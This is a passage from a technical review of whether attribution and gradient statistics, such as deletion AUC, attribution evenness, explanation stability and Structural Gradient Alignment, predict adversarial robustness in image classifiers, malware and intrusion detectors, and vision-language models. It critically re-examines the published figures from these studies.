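Deletion and insertion again rank the methods differently. IG is first or second on deletion and last or second to last on insertion, while GradCAM does the reverse. EvalAttAI ranks the methods more consistently across the networks, but its rankings are not necessarily correct. Adding the gradient of the loss to an image is a gradient attack with no limit on its size, so the plain gradient should be expected to do well.

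On CIFAR-10 and three medical datasets, Nielsen and colleagues found no general tendency for the robust networks to be more explainable. The Bayesian network did best with the input gradient. The study provides little evidence about adversarial robustness, however, because Nielsen and colleagues attacked none of the networks. They trained their "robust" ResNet-18 on images with Gaussian noise instead of adversarial examples.

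EvalAttAI would also be awkward as a robustness proxy. It changes the input in proportion to the attribution map, so a network with small gradients receives a small change and may keep its accuracy for that reason alone. Nielsen and colleagues divide by the accuracy under random noise, but the size of that noise does not depend on the network's gradients.

### Deleted images are unlike training images

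Networks seldom see photographs with grey holes during training, so if the probability drops after a deletion, the cause may be the missing information or the unfamiliar look of the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) report figures that help to separate these causes in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divided ImageNet images into 16 patches and deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage. They then fine-tuned each network on a training set in which half the images had one random patch missing, and repeated the test.

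| Network | Accuracy on intact images, % | One patch deleted, % | One patch deleted, after fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 81.4 | 57.9 | 64.6 |
| B-cos ResNet-50, built to be interpretable | 75.9 | 34.1 | 38.3 |

ResNet-50 and its B-cos version have almost the same accuracy on intact images, but fine-tuning recovered 12 of the 34 points that ResNet-50 had lost and only 4 of the 42 that the B-cos version had lost. Deletion scores thus depend partly on a network's robustness to blanked-out patches, which is different from robustness to small adversarial changes. Hesse and colleagues compared architectures but not adversarial training, so their results don't show whether such training makes a network more or less tolerant of missing patches.

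The paper's own measure correlates the attribution within each patch with the drop in the logit when that patch is removed. The correlation is computed on ranks, so a change in confidence alone cannot improve it. But the measure requires about seven hours of fine-tuning for a ResNet-50, and the fine-tuned network may not be as robust as the original.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) lists several other corrections. ROAR retrains the network on images with pixels removed. ROAD showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. It fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining. F-Fidelity and GOAR are newer attempts to make the evaluation less sensitive to unfamiliar inputs.

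Bhusal and colleagues applied ROAD to the standard and adversarially trained networks whose sparsity and stability they had measured. A higher score means accuracy falls faster as the top-ranked pixels are removed.

| Dataset | ROAD, input gradient, standard → robust | ROAD, IG, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
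| Imagenette | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The score rises in three of the six comparisons and falls slightly in the two for Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy improved the most. The test set includes only images that every network classifies correctly, so the accuracy curves start at the same height. Confidence can still affect the curves, because a network with small margins changes its prediction after losing less evidence.

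### Deletion AUC against robust accuracy

No published study appears to correlate deletion AUC with robust accuracy. In a rough test using figures from Nourelahi and colleagues, the Spearman correlation between average deletion AUC and PGD accuracy is 0.01 across all 12 networks.

The two AdvProp networks strongly influence this result, and their PGD accuracies are hard to believe. At 69% and 74%, they are within nine points of clean accuracy and about twice the PGD accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained only on attacked images. A stronger attack, or one that does not use gradients, might give much lower figures.

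Without the AdvProp networks, ranking by low deletion AUC places the robust network ahead of the standard one in all 25 mixed pairs, formed from five robust and five standard networks. Mean confidence does the same with one forward pass per image. Among the five robust networks, however, deletion AUC orders only one of the ten pairs correctly, and with IG alone it orders none, because the more robust networks have higher AUCs. Clean accuracy orders all ten correctly. Dividing deletion AUC by confidence reduces the number of correct mixed pairs from 25 to 19 and raises the number of correct pairs among the robust networks from one to four, which is about what chance would give.

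The pointing accuracy of the input gradient does much better on the same ten networks. It orders all 25 mixed pairs and nine of the ten robust pairs correctly, but measuring it requires hand-drawn boxes. Since clean accuracy alone orders all ten robust pairs correctly, five architectures are too few to tell whether the gradients add information beyond clean accuracy.

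## Correlation studies on Android malware detectors

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) ran an early direct test of attribution statistics as a measure of robustness. They attacked five malware detectors, measured how evenly each spread its attribution over an app's features, and correlated that evenness with robustness to the attacks. Some of the correlations were around 0.9.

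### An attacker who can only add features

The detectors represent an app as a long list of binary features. Each feature is 1 if the app has a particular property, such as permission to send text messages or a call to a certain system function, and 0 if it doesn't. Each app has only a small fraction of these properties, so nearly all the values are 0.

Removing a feature could break the malware, but its author can easily add permissions and calls that the app never uses. The main experiments therefore let the attacker change up to $\varepsilon$ features from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. Spread-out weights help against this sparse attack because no single change moves the score very far, so Melis and colleagues expected detectors with more even attributions to be harder to evade.

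### Two measures of evenness

Let $r$ be an attribution vector with $m$ entries, sorted from the largest absolute score to the smallest. The first measure starts from the share of the attribution that the top $k$ features hold,

$$F_k = \frac{|r_1| + \dots + |r_k|}{\|r\|_1}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_1(r) = \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(1 - F_k)$$

and the second compares the total with the largest score:

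$$\mathcal{E}_2(r) = \frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\|r\|_1}{\|r\|_\infty}$$

$\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{E}_2$ both equal 1 when all scores have the same size. When one feature has all the attribution, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is 0 and $\mathcal{E}_2$ is $1/m$. For scores of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the largest one, two, three and four scores make up 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 1 of the total, which gives $\mathcal{E}_1 = 0.58$ and $\mathcal{E}_2 = 0.5$.

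The first measure is the Gini index turned upside down. A little algebra gives

$$\mathcal{E}_1 = 1 - \frac{m}{m-1}\,G$$

so for large $m$ it is practically $1 - G$. Evenness and sparsity proxies therefore use the same number but make opposite predictions about robustness.

The choice of $m$ matters because most scores are zero. Melis and colleagues state that they used $m = 1{,}000$. With that value, an app with 43 features and perfectly even scores would have an $\mathcal{E}_2$ of 0.043, and evenness would mostly reflect the number of features in the app. But the values they publish for two example apps imply an $m$ of 43 for one and about 205 for the other, presumably the number of features in each app.

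### Data, detectors and the robustness score

The experiments use two collections of real apps. Drebin has 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps from 2010 to 2012, and Tesseract has 116,993 benign and 12,735 malicious ones from 2014 to 2016. Tesseract is harder, since typically only 4 to 10 commercial scanners flag its malware, compared with 30 to 35 for Drebin. In each of five runs, the researchers trained on 60,000 randomly chosen apps and tested on the rest.

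Four of the five detectors are linear: logistic regression, ridge regression, a standard support vector machine (SVM) and Sec-SVM, which caps the size of every weight. The fifth, an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, is nonlinear and scores an app by its similarity to training examples.

The robustness score averages over attack sizes:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell_i}\Big]$$

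where $\ell_i$ is the detector's loss on app $i$ after an attack that adds $\varepsilon$ features. A loss of zero contributes 1, and a large loss contributes almost nothing. With $n = 1$, the formula gives a score for a single app, and the main correlations use these individual scores. They therefore concern the ranking of inputs within one model.

### The correlations

Melis and colleagues computed attributions for 1,000 malware samples per dataset using the plain gradient, gradient times input, and integrated gradients (IG) with an all-zero baseline. The last two methods give identical attributions for linear detectors. The table shows Pearson correlations between attribution evenness and adversarial robustness.

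| Detector and attribution | Drebin, $\mathcal{E}_1$ | Drebin, $\mathcal{E}_2$ | Tesseract, $\mathcal{E}_1$ | Tesseract, $\mathcal{E}_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear SVM, IG | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Nonlinear SVM, gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Nonlinear SVM, plain gradient | 0.04 | 0.68 | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| Sec-SVM, IG | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression, IG | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
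| Linear SVM, IG | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Ridge regression, IG | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

For the nonlinear SVM with IG and $\mathcal{E}_1$, Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.77 on Drebin and 0.61 on Tesseract. If we ignore ties, ranking apps by evenness therefore orders more than 88% of pairs correctly on Drebin and about 80% on Tesseract. For ridge regression on Tesseract, $\tau$ is 0.17 with one measure and 0.07 with the other, so ranking by evenness orders fewer than 60% of pairs correctly.

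These coefficients probably come from about 100 apps each. The paper mentions both 100 and 1,000, but its p-value of 0.709 for the correlation of 0.04 fits 100 apps; with 1,000, the p-value would be about 0.2. The high correlations are convincing even with 100 apps. The two coefficients for ridge regression on Tesseract are not significant at the usual 5% level, although the paper describes all the Tesseract results for IG and gradient times input as significant at 1%.

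### Why the plain gradient fails

In a linear detector, the gradient is the weight vector, so its evenness is the same for every app and cannot correlate with robustness. In the nonlinear SVM, the gradient varies between apps, but the vast majority of its entries are derivatives for features the app lacks. Gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline give those features a score of zero, so the evenness of these attributions describes only the features that are present.

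With $\mathcal{E}_2$, the plain gradient's correlation is 0.68 on Drebin but −0.58 on Tesseract. A strong negative correlation could still be useful if its sign were predictable, but here an evaluator who calibrated the statistic on one dataset would rank the apps in the other roughly backwards.

Dropping the absent features makes sense for explaining a prediction but is harder to justify for measuring robustness to this attack, because the attacker can change only those features. IG gives no information about them, just as it gave none about black pixels in the four-pixel example. Evenness over the present features can indicate robustness only indirectly, for instance if a detector that spreads its weight over them also avoids large weights on the absent ones.

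### The detector's score as a rival

For the linear detectors, an app's score before the attack should predict its robustness much better than gradient statistics do, and it takes only one forward pass to compute. Adding a feature to an app changes a linear score by that feature's weight, so the best attack adds the missing features with the most negative weights. Each app contains so few of the possible features that nearly the same ones are available to add to every app, and the attacks reduce every score by nearly the same amount. The number of additions an app withstands therefore depends almost entirely on its starting score.

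Suppose a detector gives one suspicious feature a weight of 2.5, two others a weight of 0.5 each, and many harmless features a weight of −0.5 each. App A has the 2.5 feature and one of the 0.5 features, so its score is 3. App B has both 0.5 features, so its score is 1. An attacker must add six harmless features to bring A's score to zero but only two for B, even though B's attribution is perfectly even ($\mathcal{E}_1 = 1$) and A's is much less so ($\mathcal{E}_1 = 0.33$).

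Evenness correlated positively with robustness in the real data, perhaps because apps with more suspicious features tend to have both higher scores and more even attributions. But Melis and colleagues don't report how well the score alone predicts robustness, so their results cannot show that evenness adds anything to it. For four of the five detectors, an evaluator can calculate exactly how many added features an app withstands by sorting the weights of its missing features and adding them to the score, most negative first, until it reaches zero. These detectors therefore don't need a proxy to avoid a computationally intensive attack.

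The nonlinear SVM is more interesting because it has the highest correlations and no such shortcut. A natural alternative would be a first-order version of the same calculation, which uses the gradient at the app to estimate the effect of each possible addition. It requires one gradient, as gradient times input does, and it uses both the score and the features that the attacker can change.

### Clean or attacked apps

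Evenness saves computation only if the attributions come from clean apps. The paper is inconsistent about whether they do. The method overview mentions attributions for manipulated malware and the diagram caption refers to adversarial apps, but the description of the experiments mentions only malware from the test set. Melis and colleagues also say the main advantage of their measures is that they don't require attack simulations, which would not be true if the measures needed attacked apps.

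If the attributions did come from attacked apps, the correlations would also be harder to interpret. The attack adds features with negative scores, which enter the evenness calculation, so evenness would partly reflect the attack. For an app with 43 features, 50 additions would more than double the number of nonzero scores.

The two example apps have almost certainly not been adversarially modified, because all the detectors still classify them as malware. One belongs to the FakeInstaller family, which sends text messages to premium-rate numbers, and the other belongs to the Plankton family.

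| App and detector | $\mathcal{E}_1$ | $\mathcal{E}_2$ | Additions needed to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeInstaller, nonlinear SVM | 0.46 | 0.22 | 6 |
| FakeInstaller, Sec-SVM | 0.73 | 0.66 | 31 |
| Plankton, nonlinear SVM | 0.61 | 0.26 | 31 |
| Plankton, Sec-SVM | 0.63 | 0.53 | 39 |

Melis and colleagues point out that, for each app, the detector with the more even attribution is harder to evade. Within Sec-SVM, however, the app with the less even attribution, Plankton, needs more additions to evade detection.

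### From apps to models, and to other attacks

Melis and colleagues also compared detectors by plotting average evenness against the mean detection rate under attacks of 1 to 50 additions. With IG and gradient times input, the two were significantly related in most cases. This is the part of the study relevant to choosing between models, and it covers only five of them. Sec-SVM was particularly robust, failing only after more than 20 additions on average, but its cap on the weights also forces them to be even. Its detection rate on unmodified apps was slightly lower than the others', so that rate might also have distinguished it.

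None of the five detectors is a neural network, and Melis and colleagues limit their claim to sparse attacks on binary features. This restriction is essential because the relation probably reverses for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on images. In the comparison by Bhusal and colleagues, adversarial training raised the Gini index of IG on all three image datasets, and so lowered $\mathcal{E}_1$. Selecting for the most even attribution would therefore have picked the standard network on all three.

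### Explanation stability in other security classifiers

A July 2026 study covers more recent security data but tests a different statistic. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, examined classifiers for phishing links and network intrusions under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of up to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over attack sizes. Their Explainability Stability Index (ESI) describes how attributions drift under the same attacks:

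$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar{D}(\varepsilon)}{\bar{D}(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $\bar{D}(\varepsilon)$ is the mean absolute change in the attributions at attack size $\varepsilon$. The attributions are SHAP values, which divide the output among the features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

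ESI needs attacked inputs at every size, so it saves no computation. It also measures only the shape of the drift curve, so if drift grows linearly, ESI is 0.5 whether the final drift is small or large.

The study gives ESI values only for random forests, which average many decision trees, and XGBoost, which adds up small corrections from many trees. Each table cell lists the random forest first and XGBoost second. Square Attack is the gradient-free random search that AutoAttack also includes, and ZOO estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time.

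| Dataset | Robustness index, Square Attack | ESI, ZOO | ESI, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.793, 0.362 | 0.287, 0.111 | 0.230, 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.184, 0.299 | 0.142, 0.068 | 0.184, 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.482, 0.460 | 0.214, 0.159 | both about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.492, 0.438 | 0.140, 0.056 | 0.093, 0.176 |

ESI under ZOO picks the more robust model on three of the four datasets, but so would always picking the random forest. Under Square Attack, ESI is right on one dataset, wrong on two and tied on one. The values also vary considerably between runs. On NF-ToN-IoT, the gap between the two models under ZOO averaged 0.025 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

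On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost has a higher ESI than the random forest under Square Attack, even though its attributions changed about ten times as much. The ESI's normalisation hides this difference in size, and XGBoost's drift grew gradually while the random forest's was near its maximum from the smallest attack. Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that robustness and explanation stability need separate measurements.

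In their results on the phishing data, XGBoost also had a robustness index of 0.980 under ZOO but only 0.362 under Square Attack. XGBoost's output is constant within small regions, so the gradients ZOO estimates are almost always zero and give it no direction in which to change the input. A gradient norm would misleadingly make such a model look almost perfectly robust.

### Neural detectors

No published study appears to have repeated the evenness test on neural malware or intrusion detectors. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked a small neural network but report no ESI for it. They show only that the phishing features with the largest gradients also had the SHAP values that drifted most, which compares features within one model and does not measure the model's robustness. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has most of what a test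 needs, since its protocol measures the entropy, sparsity and stability of attributions and includes FGSM and PGD attacks on a neural intrusion detector.

Another recent experiment suggests that the location of the attribution may matter as much as its evenness. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) examines MalConv, a neural network that classifies programs from their raw bytes. Under gradient times input, 86% of the attribution fell in the body of the file and 0.8% in the DOS header, a short block at the start. An attack that alters only this header evaded detection for 0.1% of 1,000 malware files, which the study explains by the header's small share of the attribution. The experiment covers only one model and one attack, but the share of the attribution that lies where the attacker can make changes could be compared across many detectors. For an attacker who can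 only add features, that share is always zero under IG with a zero baseline, so the comparison would need a different baseline or the plain gradient.

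## Ranking studies on image classifiers and vision-language models

A researcher can test whether a gradient statistic can be used to choose between models by ranking trained networks twice, once by the statistic and once by their robustness to an attack, and counting the pairs that both rankings put in the same order. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* does this for 38 image systems and a score called Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA).

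### How Structural Gradient Alignment works

SGA puts a number on the observation that the loss gradients of robust networks tend to follow the visible edges in an image. For each model and image, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take the model's own prediction as the label, so that the image needs none.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label with respect to the pixels.
3. Replace every entry of the gradient by its sign. A retention rule may first set small entries to zero.
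4. Turn both the image and the sign map into greyscale pictures and smooth them in the same way.
5. Measure the edge strength at each pixel of both pictures, from the differences between its neighbours. Mark only the strongest edges, for example the top 5%.
6. Score how well the two edge maps coincide.

A model's score is the average over ten images. One of the available similarity measures is the Dice coefficient,

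$$\mathrm{Dice}(A, B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of marked pixels. If each map marks 2,500 pixels and 500 of them coincide, the score is 0.2. Two unrelated maps that each mark 5% of the pixels would score about 0.05.

SGA drops gradient magnitudes to keep its score from depending on arbitrary units. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant leaves its signs unchanged, so the score stays the same if the retention rule keeps all entries or a fixed percentage of them. Some permitted rules use an absolute threshold instead, which makes the score depend on the gradient's size. Rescaling the logits can also change the direction of the loss gradient, so it can still affect SGA.

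The test images come from two public collections, one of celebrity faces and one of places. They are unrelated to the models' tasks, which suits an outside auditor who can access a model's gradients but not its private test set.

### Results in four pools

The study divides models into four pools and compares them only within a pool, where all models are given the same task and the same attack. Two pools contain conventional ImageNet classifiers, one tested against $\ell_2$ attacks and the other against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The third contains vision-language models, which match images with text and are used here as ImageNet classifiers. The fourth contains large vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text. The reference ranking orders models by their accuracy under 50-step PGD, measured on labelled test images that every model in the pool handles correctly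 before the attack.

The table gives pairwise agreement with this ranking, averaged over the two image collections. CLEVER and linearized robustness are the two margin-based distance estimates, and FGSM is the one-step attack.

| Pool | Models | SGA | CLEVER | Linearized robustness | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, $\ell_2$ | 13 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Classifiers, $\ell_\infty$ | 14 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
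| Vision-language, $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Large vision-language, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

SGA averages 0.837 over all eight combinations of pool and image collection, 9.4 points above linearized robustness, the best baseline overall. On the six combinations that involve classification, SGA averages 0.873, six points above CLEVER, the best baseline there at 0.813. Linearized robustness averages 0.794 on those six.

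The comparison put both baselines, CLEVER and linearized robustness, at a disadvantage. CLEVER used 500 sampled gradients per estimate, about a thousandth of the number in its original procedure. Linearized robustness uses the Euclidean norm of the gradient, which is the correct dual norm only for the first pool. Neither method has a natural definition for the large vision-language models, because free text has no competing class and therefore no margin, so the researchers used 10 minus the loss in place of the margin. A model's loss on its own preferred answer is usually small, so this numerator probably varies little, which makes linearized robustness little more than the inverse of the loss-gradient norm. If so, its agreement of 0.59 roughly measures how well the gradient norm alone ranks five models.

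### What a simpler rule would score

The first pool contains three ResNet variants, each trained against $\ell_2$ attacks at four different budgets, plus one standard network. In the reference ranking, every network trained at a larger budget ranks above every network trained at a smaller one. A proxy based only on training budget, with ties broken at random, would therefore order 66 pairs correctly and, on average, half of the other 12, for an agreement of 0.92. SGA scores higher, at 0.96, but similar networks that differ mainly in the strength of robust training are an easy test, as they were for the alignment score of Etmann and colleagues.

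The five large vision-language models share one language model and differ only in the network that processes the image. Four of these image networks had robust training, and their PGD accuracies are between 85% and 91%. The fifth had no robust training, and its PGD accuracy is 58%. A method that could only identify the model without robust training would rank four of the ten pairs correctly and, by chance, half of the remaining six, for a score of 0.70. SGA scored 0.76 with faces and 0.70 with places, so there is little evidence that it can rank the four robustly trained models.

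For the 14 $\ell_\infty$ classifiers, the study also lists clean accuracies and published AutoAttack results, so SGA can be compared with clean accuracy, the most obvious alternative. Clean accuracy agrees with the PGD ranking on 71 of the 91 pairs (0.78), well below SGA. But nine of its 20 errors involve the single standard network, which has high clean accuracy and no robustness. Among the 13 robust networks, clean accuracy orders 0.86 of the pairs correctly under PGD and 0.87 under AutoAttack. If SGA always places the standard network last, its agreement on the same pairs is 0.84 to 0.85 under PGD and 0.87 to 0.88 under AutoAttack. If it sometimes misplaces that network, its agreement among the robust ones is higher. So SGA detects the one undefended model, but it appears to rank the defended ones about as well as clean accuracy does.

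That may still be useful to an auditor who has no labelled test images and so cannot measure clean accuracy. When labels are available, clean accuracy can give much the same ranking of robust networks with one forward pass per image.

Someone using SGA to choose the vision-language model that best resists $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have discarded the most robust one in the pool. PGD ranks ViT-L-14_TeCoA4 first, with 30% robust accuracy against 24% for the runner-up, but SGA ranks it fifth out of seven in 84% of the batches of faces and in every batch of places. SGA puts the other six models in nearly the right order, since moving this one to fifth place in the reference ranking would raise SGA's agreement on faces from 0.80 to 0.97. The researchers suggest that the attack and the gradient structure may capture different properties of the model.

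### Choosing among 4,608 configurations

The steps of SGA offer a choice of 16 retention rules, 12 kinds of smoothing, eight edge thresholds and three similarity measures, which makes 4,608 configurations. Different configurations can rank the same models differently. The headline result uses the configuration that spreads the pool's scores out the most. Choosing it this way requires no knowledge of the models' robustness, but there is no theoretical reason why the widest spread should give the best ranking. This choice also makes the scores depend on the pool, so adding one model could change the order of the others.

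The study tries three alternatives:

- In the transfer protocol, the researchers pick a configuration on other models and then freeze it. Average agreement is 0.835.
- In the calibrated protocol, they pick the configuration that best orders models whose robustness they already know. Agreement rises to 0.854, but in the main experiment they assume that the order of every model except one is known.
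- With hindsight, choosing the best configuration for each batch of images gives 0.978.

The transfer protocol is closest to how an auditor would score a single new model, but its average does not show that SGA fell below CLEVER on the $\ell_\infty$ classifiers. There, the frozen configuration scored 0.79 with faces and 0.81 with places, while CLEVER scored 0.80 and 0.85. SGA's lead over CLEVER in that pool therefore depends on choosing the configuration separately for each batch.

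The researchers take the figure of 0.978 as a sign that better ways of choosing a configuration could greatly improve SGA. Part of that figure comes from having many attempts. Five models can be ordered in only 120 ways, so 4,608 random orderings would almost certainly include the correct one. With 14 models, the best of 4,608 random orderings would agree with the reference on about 85% of pairs. The hindsight score of 0.96 to 0.97 for that pool is clearly better than luck, but a near-perfect hindsight score in the two smaller pools means very little.

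### Does the layout of the gradient matter?

The researchers shuffled the pixels of each gradient to test whether SGA depends on where the gradient is large or only on the values it contains. Each pixel kept its three colour values but moved to a random position, which was the same for all models. Average agreement fell from 0.837 to 0.621. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, about two thirds of the signal disappeared, so most of it depends on the spatial layout.

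The average conceals a sharp difference between the pools, however.

| Pool | SGA, original gradients | SGA, shuffled gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, $\ell_2$ | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Classifiers, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Vision-language | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Large vision-language | 0.73 | 0.44 |

More than two thirds of the signal remains after shuffling for the conventional classifiers, but none remains for the two kinds of vision-language model. Even with all edges destroyed, SGA ranks the $\ell_\infty$ classifiers slightly better than linearized robustness does.

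A likely source of the remaining signal is the size of the gradient, which the method is supposed to ignore. Five of the 16 retention rules set entries below a fixed threshold to zero, so a network with small gradients gets a mostly blank map. The researchers chose a new configuration for the shuffled gradients by picking the one with the widest spread, which could well have favoured such a threshold. Running the shuffled test with only the scale-free rules would settle this.

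### Runtime and the comparison with one-step attacks

SGA ranks all 14 $\ell_\infty$ classifiers with ten public images in 18.2 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. FGSM takes 19.4 seconds, linearized robustness 27 seconds and CLEVER about four minutes. For the five large vision-language models, SGA takes 104 seconds and CLEVER half an hour. The study compares these times with 5.4 hours for AutoAttack, but that figure is for 1,000 images on a single large model, or about 19 seconds per image. SGA takes about 0.13 seconds per image and classifier, including the time to load the models. It is therefore roughly 150 times faster per image, and the rest of the gap comes from using fewer images.

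FGSM is the most important baseline for SGA because the two take almost the same time. Two features of the test probably explain much of why FGSM, with an average agreement of 0.48, appears to do so much worse than SGA. First, with ten images, FGSM can produce only 11 different scores, from zero to ten surviving predictions, so some of the 14 models must tie. Second, the study counts every tie as an error. If a third of the pairs tied and FGSM ordered 70% of the others correctly, its agreement would be 0.47. Counting ties as half right would raise it to 0.63.

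The choice of images may also affect FGSM's agreement. An ImageNet classifier has no suitable class for most portraits, so the class it predicts may score only slightly higher than the alternatives before the attack. Robust networks tend to be less confident, and their predictions on such images may flip more easily for that reason alone. Ties and low confidence together could explain why FGSM's agreement is below 0.5 in two of the pools.

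The study reports no agreement scores for the baselines on labelled test images, but a much larger benchmark tests one-step attacks on such images. In *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained 6,466 network designs on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with FGSM and with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The Spearman correlation between the two accuracies was 0.998, but only 0.487 for the same designs with standard training. If the ranks are related as they would be in normally distributed data, these correlations correspond to pairwise agreements of about 0.98 and 0.67.

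On labelled images, a one-step attack ranked adversarially trained networks almost perfectly. Longer attacks reduce most standard networks to almost zero accuracy and leave little to rank, so the low value for those networks is weaker evidence against the one-step attack than it seems. The comparison with SGA is indirect because these networks share one training recipe and one family of designs, while the SGA pools mix several. Clean accuracy also correlates strongly with PGD accuracy here, at 0.985. Still, no evidence so far shows that SGA can beat FGSM when the evaluator has a few hundred labelled test images.

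### Proxies for untrained architectures

Wu and colleagues' benchmark took about 107,000 GPU hours. To avoid this much computation, researchers who search automatically for good network designs use zero-cost proxies, which are quantities computed on a network with random initial weights. Unlike SGA, these proxies must predict from an untrained network how robust the design will be after training.

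In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tested 15 zero-cost proxies on the same 6,466 designs, using attack results for networks with standard training. Only four of the proxies use input derivatives. Two of these, jacov and epe-nas, measure how strongly the input gradients of different images correlate. The third measures the overall size of the Jacobian, the matrix of input gradients of all the logits. The fourth estimates the curvature of the loss. Some others have names that are misleading here. For example, grad-norm is the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights, not the input.

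Lukasik and colleagues fitted a random forest to predict accuracy from all 15 proxies, then fitted another using only the proxy that mattered most in the first. The table shows $R^2$ on designs not used for fitting, for CIFAR-10 and attacks of 1/255. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and negative values mean worse than that.

| Accuracy to predict | All 15 proxies | Most important proxy alone |
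|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 (jacov) |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 (snip) |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 (jacov) |
| Adaptive PGD | 0.66 | 0.00 (jacov) |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 (snip) |

A single input-gradient statistic thus predicts clean accuracy quite well but does not predict PGD accuracy. (Snip, which did best on FGSM and Square Attack, estimates how much the loss depends on each weight.) The result varies by dataset. On a version of ImageNet with 16-pixel images and 120 classes, jacov alone reached 0.58 for PGD and 0.61 for clean accuracy. Using all 15 proxies works much better, but it takes substantial computation because the forest first had to be trained on attack results for about 5,170 trained designs.

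Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, built a proxy specifically for robustness. Apart from a constant, it is minus the product of two factors:

$$\exp(t\,\bar\Theta) \times \left\| \frac{\nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\|_2$$

Here $\bar\Theta$ measures how similar the weight gradients of different images are, $t$ is a constant that balances the factors, and $z$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1. The second factor is the change in the input gradient over a step of length $h$, so it measures gradient stability. With the paper's setting of $h = 50$ and a Euclidean length, the step moves every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.9 on the network's input scale. That is many times the usual attack budget, so the factor describes the function far from the image as well as near it.

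Feng and colleagues trained 223 designs adversarially and found a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.33 between the proxy and robust accuracy, higher than for any of the seven proxies they compared it with. At this $\tau$, the proxy and robust accuracy rank about 67% of pairs of designs in the same order. On the standard networks, $\tau$ was 0.38 for very weak attacks of 0.1/255. It rose somewhat for stronger FGSM attacks, fell for stronger PGD attacks, and vanished under adaptive PGD and Square Attack. They attribute this to standard networks having near-zero accuracy under strong attacks.

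Most of the proxy's success seems to come from the weight gradients. MGM, one of the seven competing proxies, is the same $\bar\Theta$ alone. Its $\tau$ with robust accuracy was −0.29, so reversing its sign gives 0.29. Multiplying by the input-gradient factor raised this to 0.33, a gain of two percentage points in pairwise agreement.

The theory of Feng and colleagues also has a weak step. They start from an upper bound on the loss under attack, which contains a quantity that depends on adversarial examples. To avoid computing those examples, they replace this quantity with the negative of the corresponding quantity for clean images, reasoning that clean and robust accuracy compete. But in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues, designs with higher clean accuracy were almost always more robust after adversarial training, and a design's clean accuracy after standard training had a correlation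 of 0.970 with its PGD accuracy after adversarial training. The relation may be weaker in the different family of designs that Feng and colleagues used, but a proxy for robust architectures should at least be compared with a proxy for clean accuracy that takes the same amount of compute.

A search that used the proxy to choose among 1,000 random designs took about 25 minutes. After adversarial training, the chosen network had 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best of the slower searches for robust networks in the comparison reached 48.59%, and PDARTS, which considers only clean accuracy, reached 48.52%. The comparison used one network per method, so a gap of 1.4 points is not strong evidence that the proxy finds more robust designs than the other searches. *TRNAS*, from 2025, proposes another training-free robustness score, the R-Score.

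### Gradient norms across many trained models

The size of the input gradient is the simplest statistic, and two studies have each measured it on more than a thousand trained networks. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) produced the attack results for standard training that the zero-cost studies use. They also computed the size of the Jacobian for every design, before and after training, on ten batches of 256 images. They found that designs with a smaller Jacobian tended to be more robust against small attacks, but the correlation was poor for larger attacks. *DSRNA* (2020) had earlier used a norm of the Jacobian to search for robust designs.

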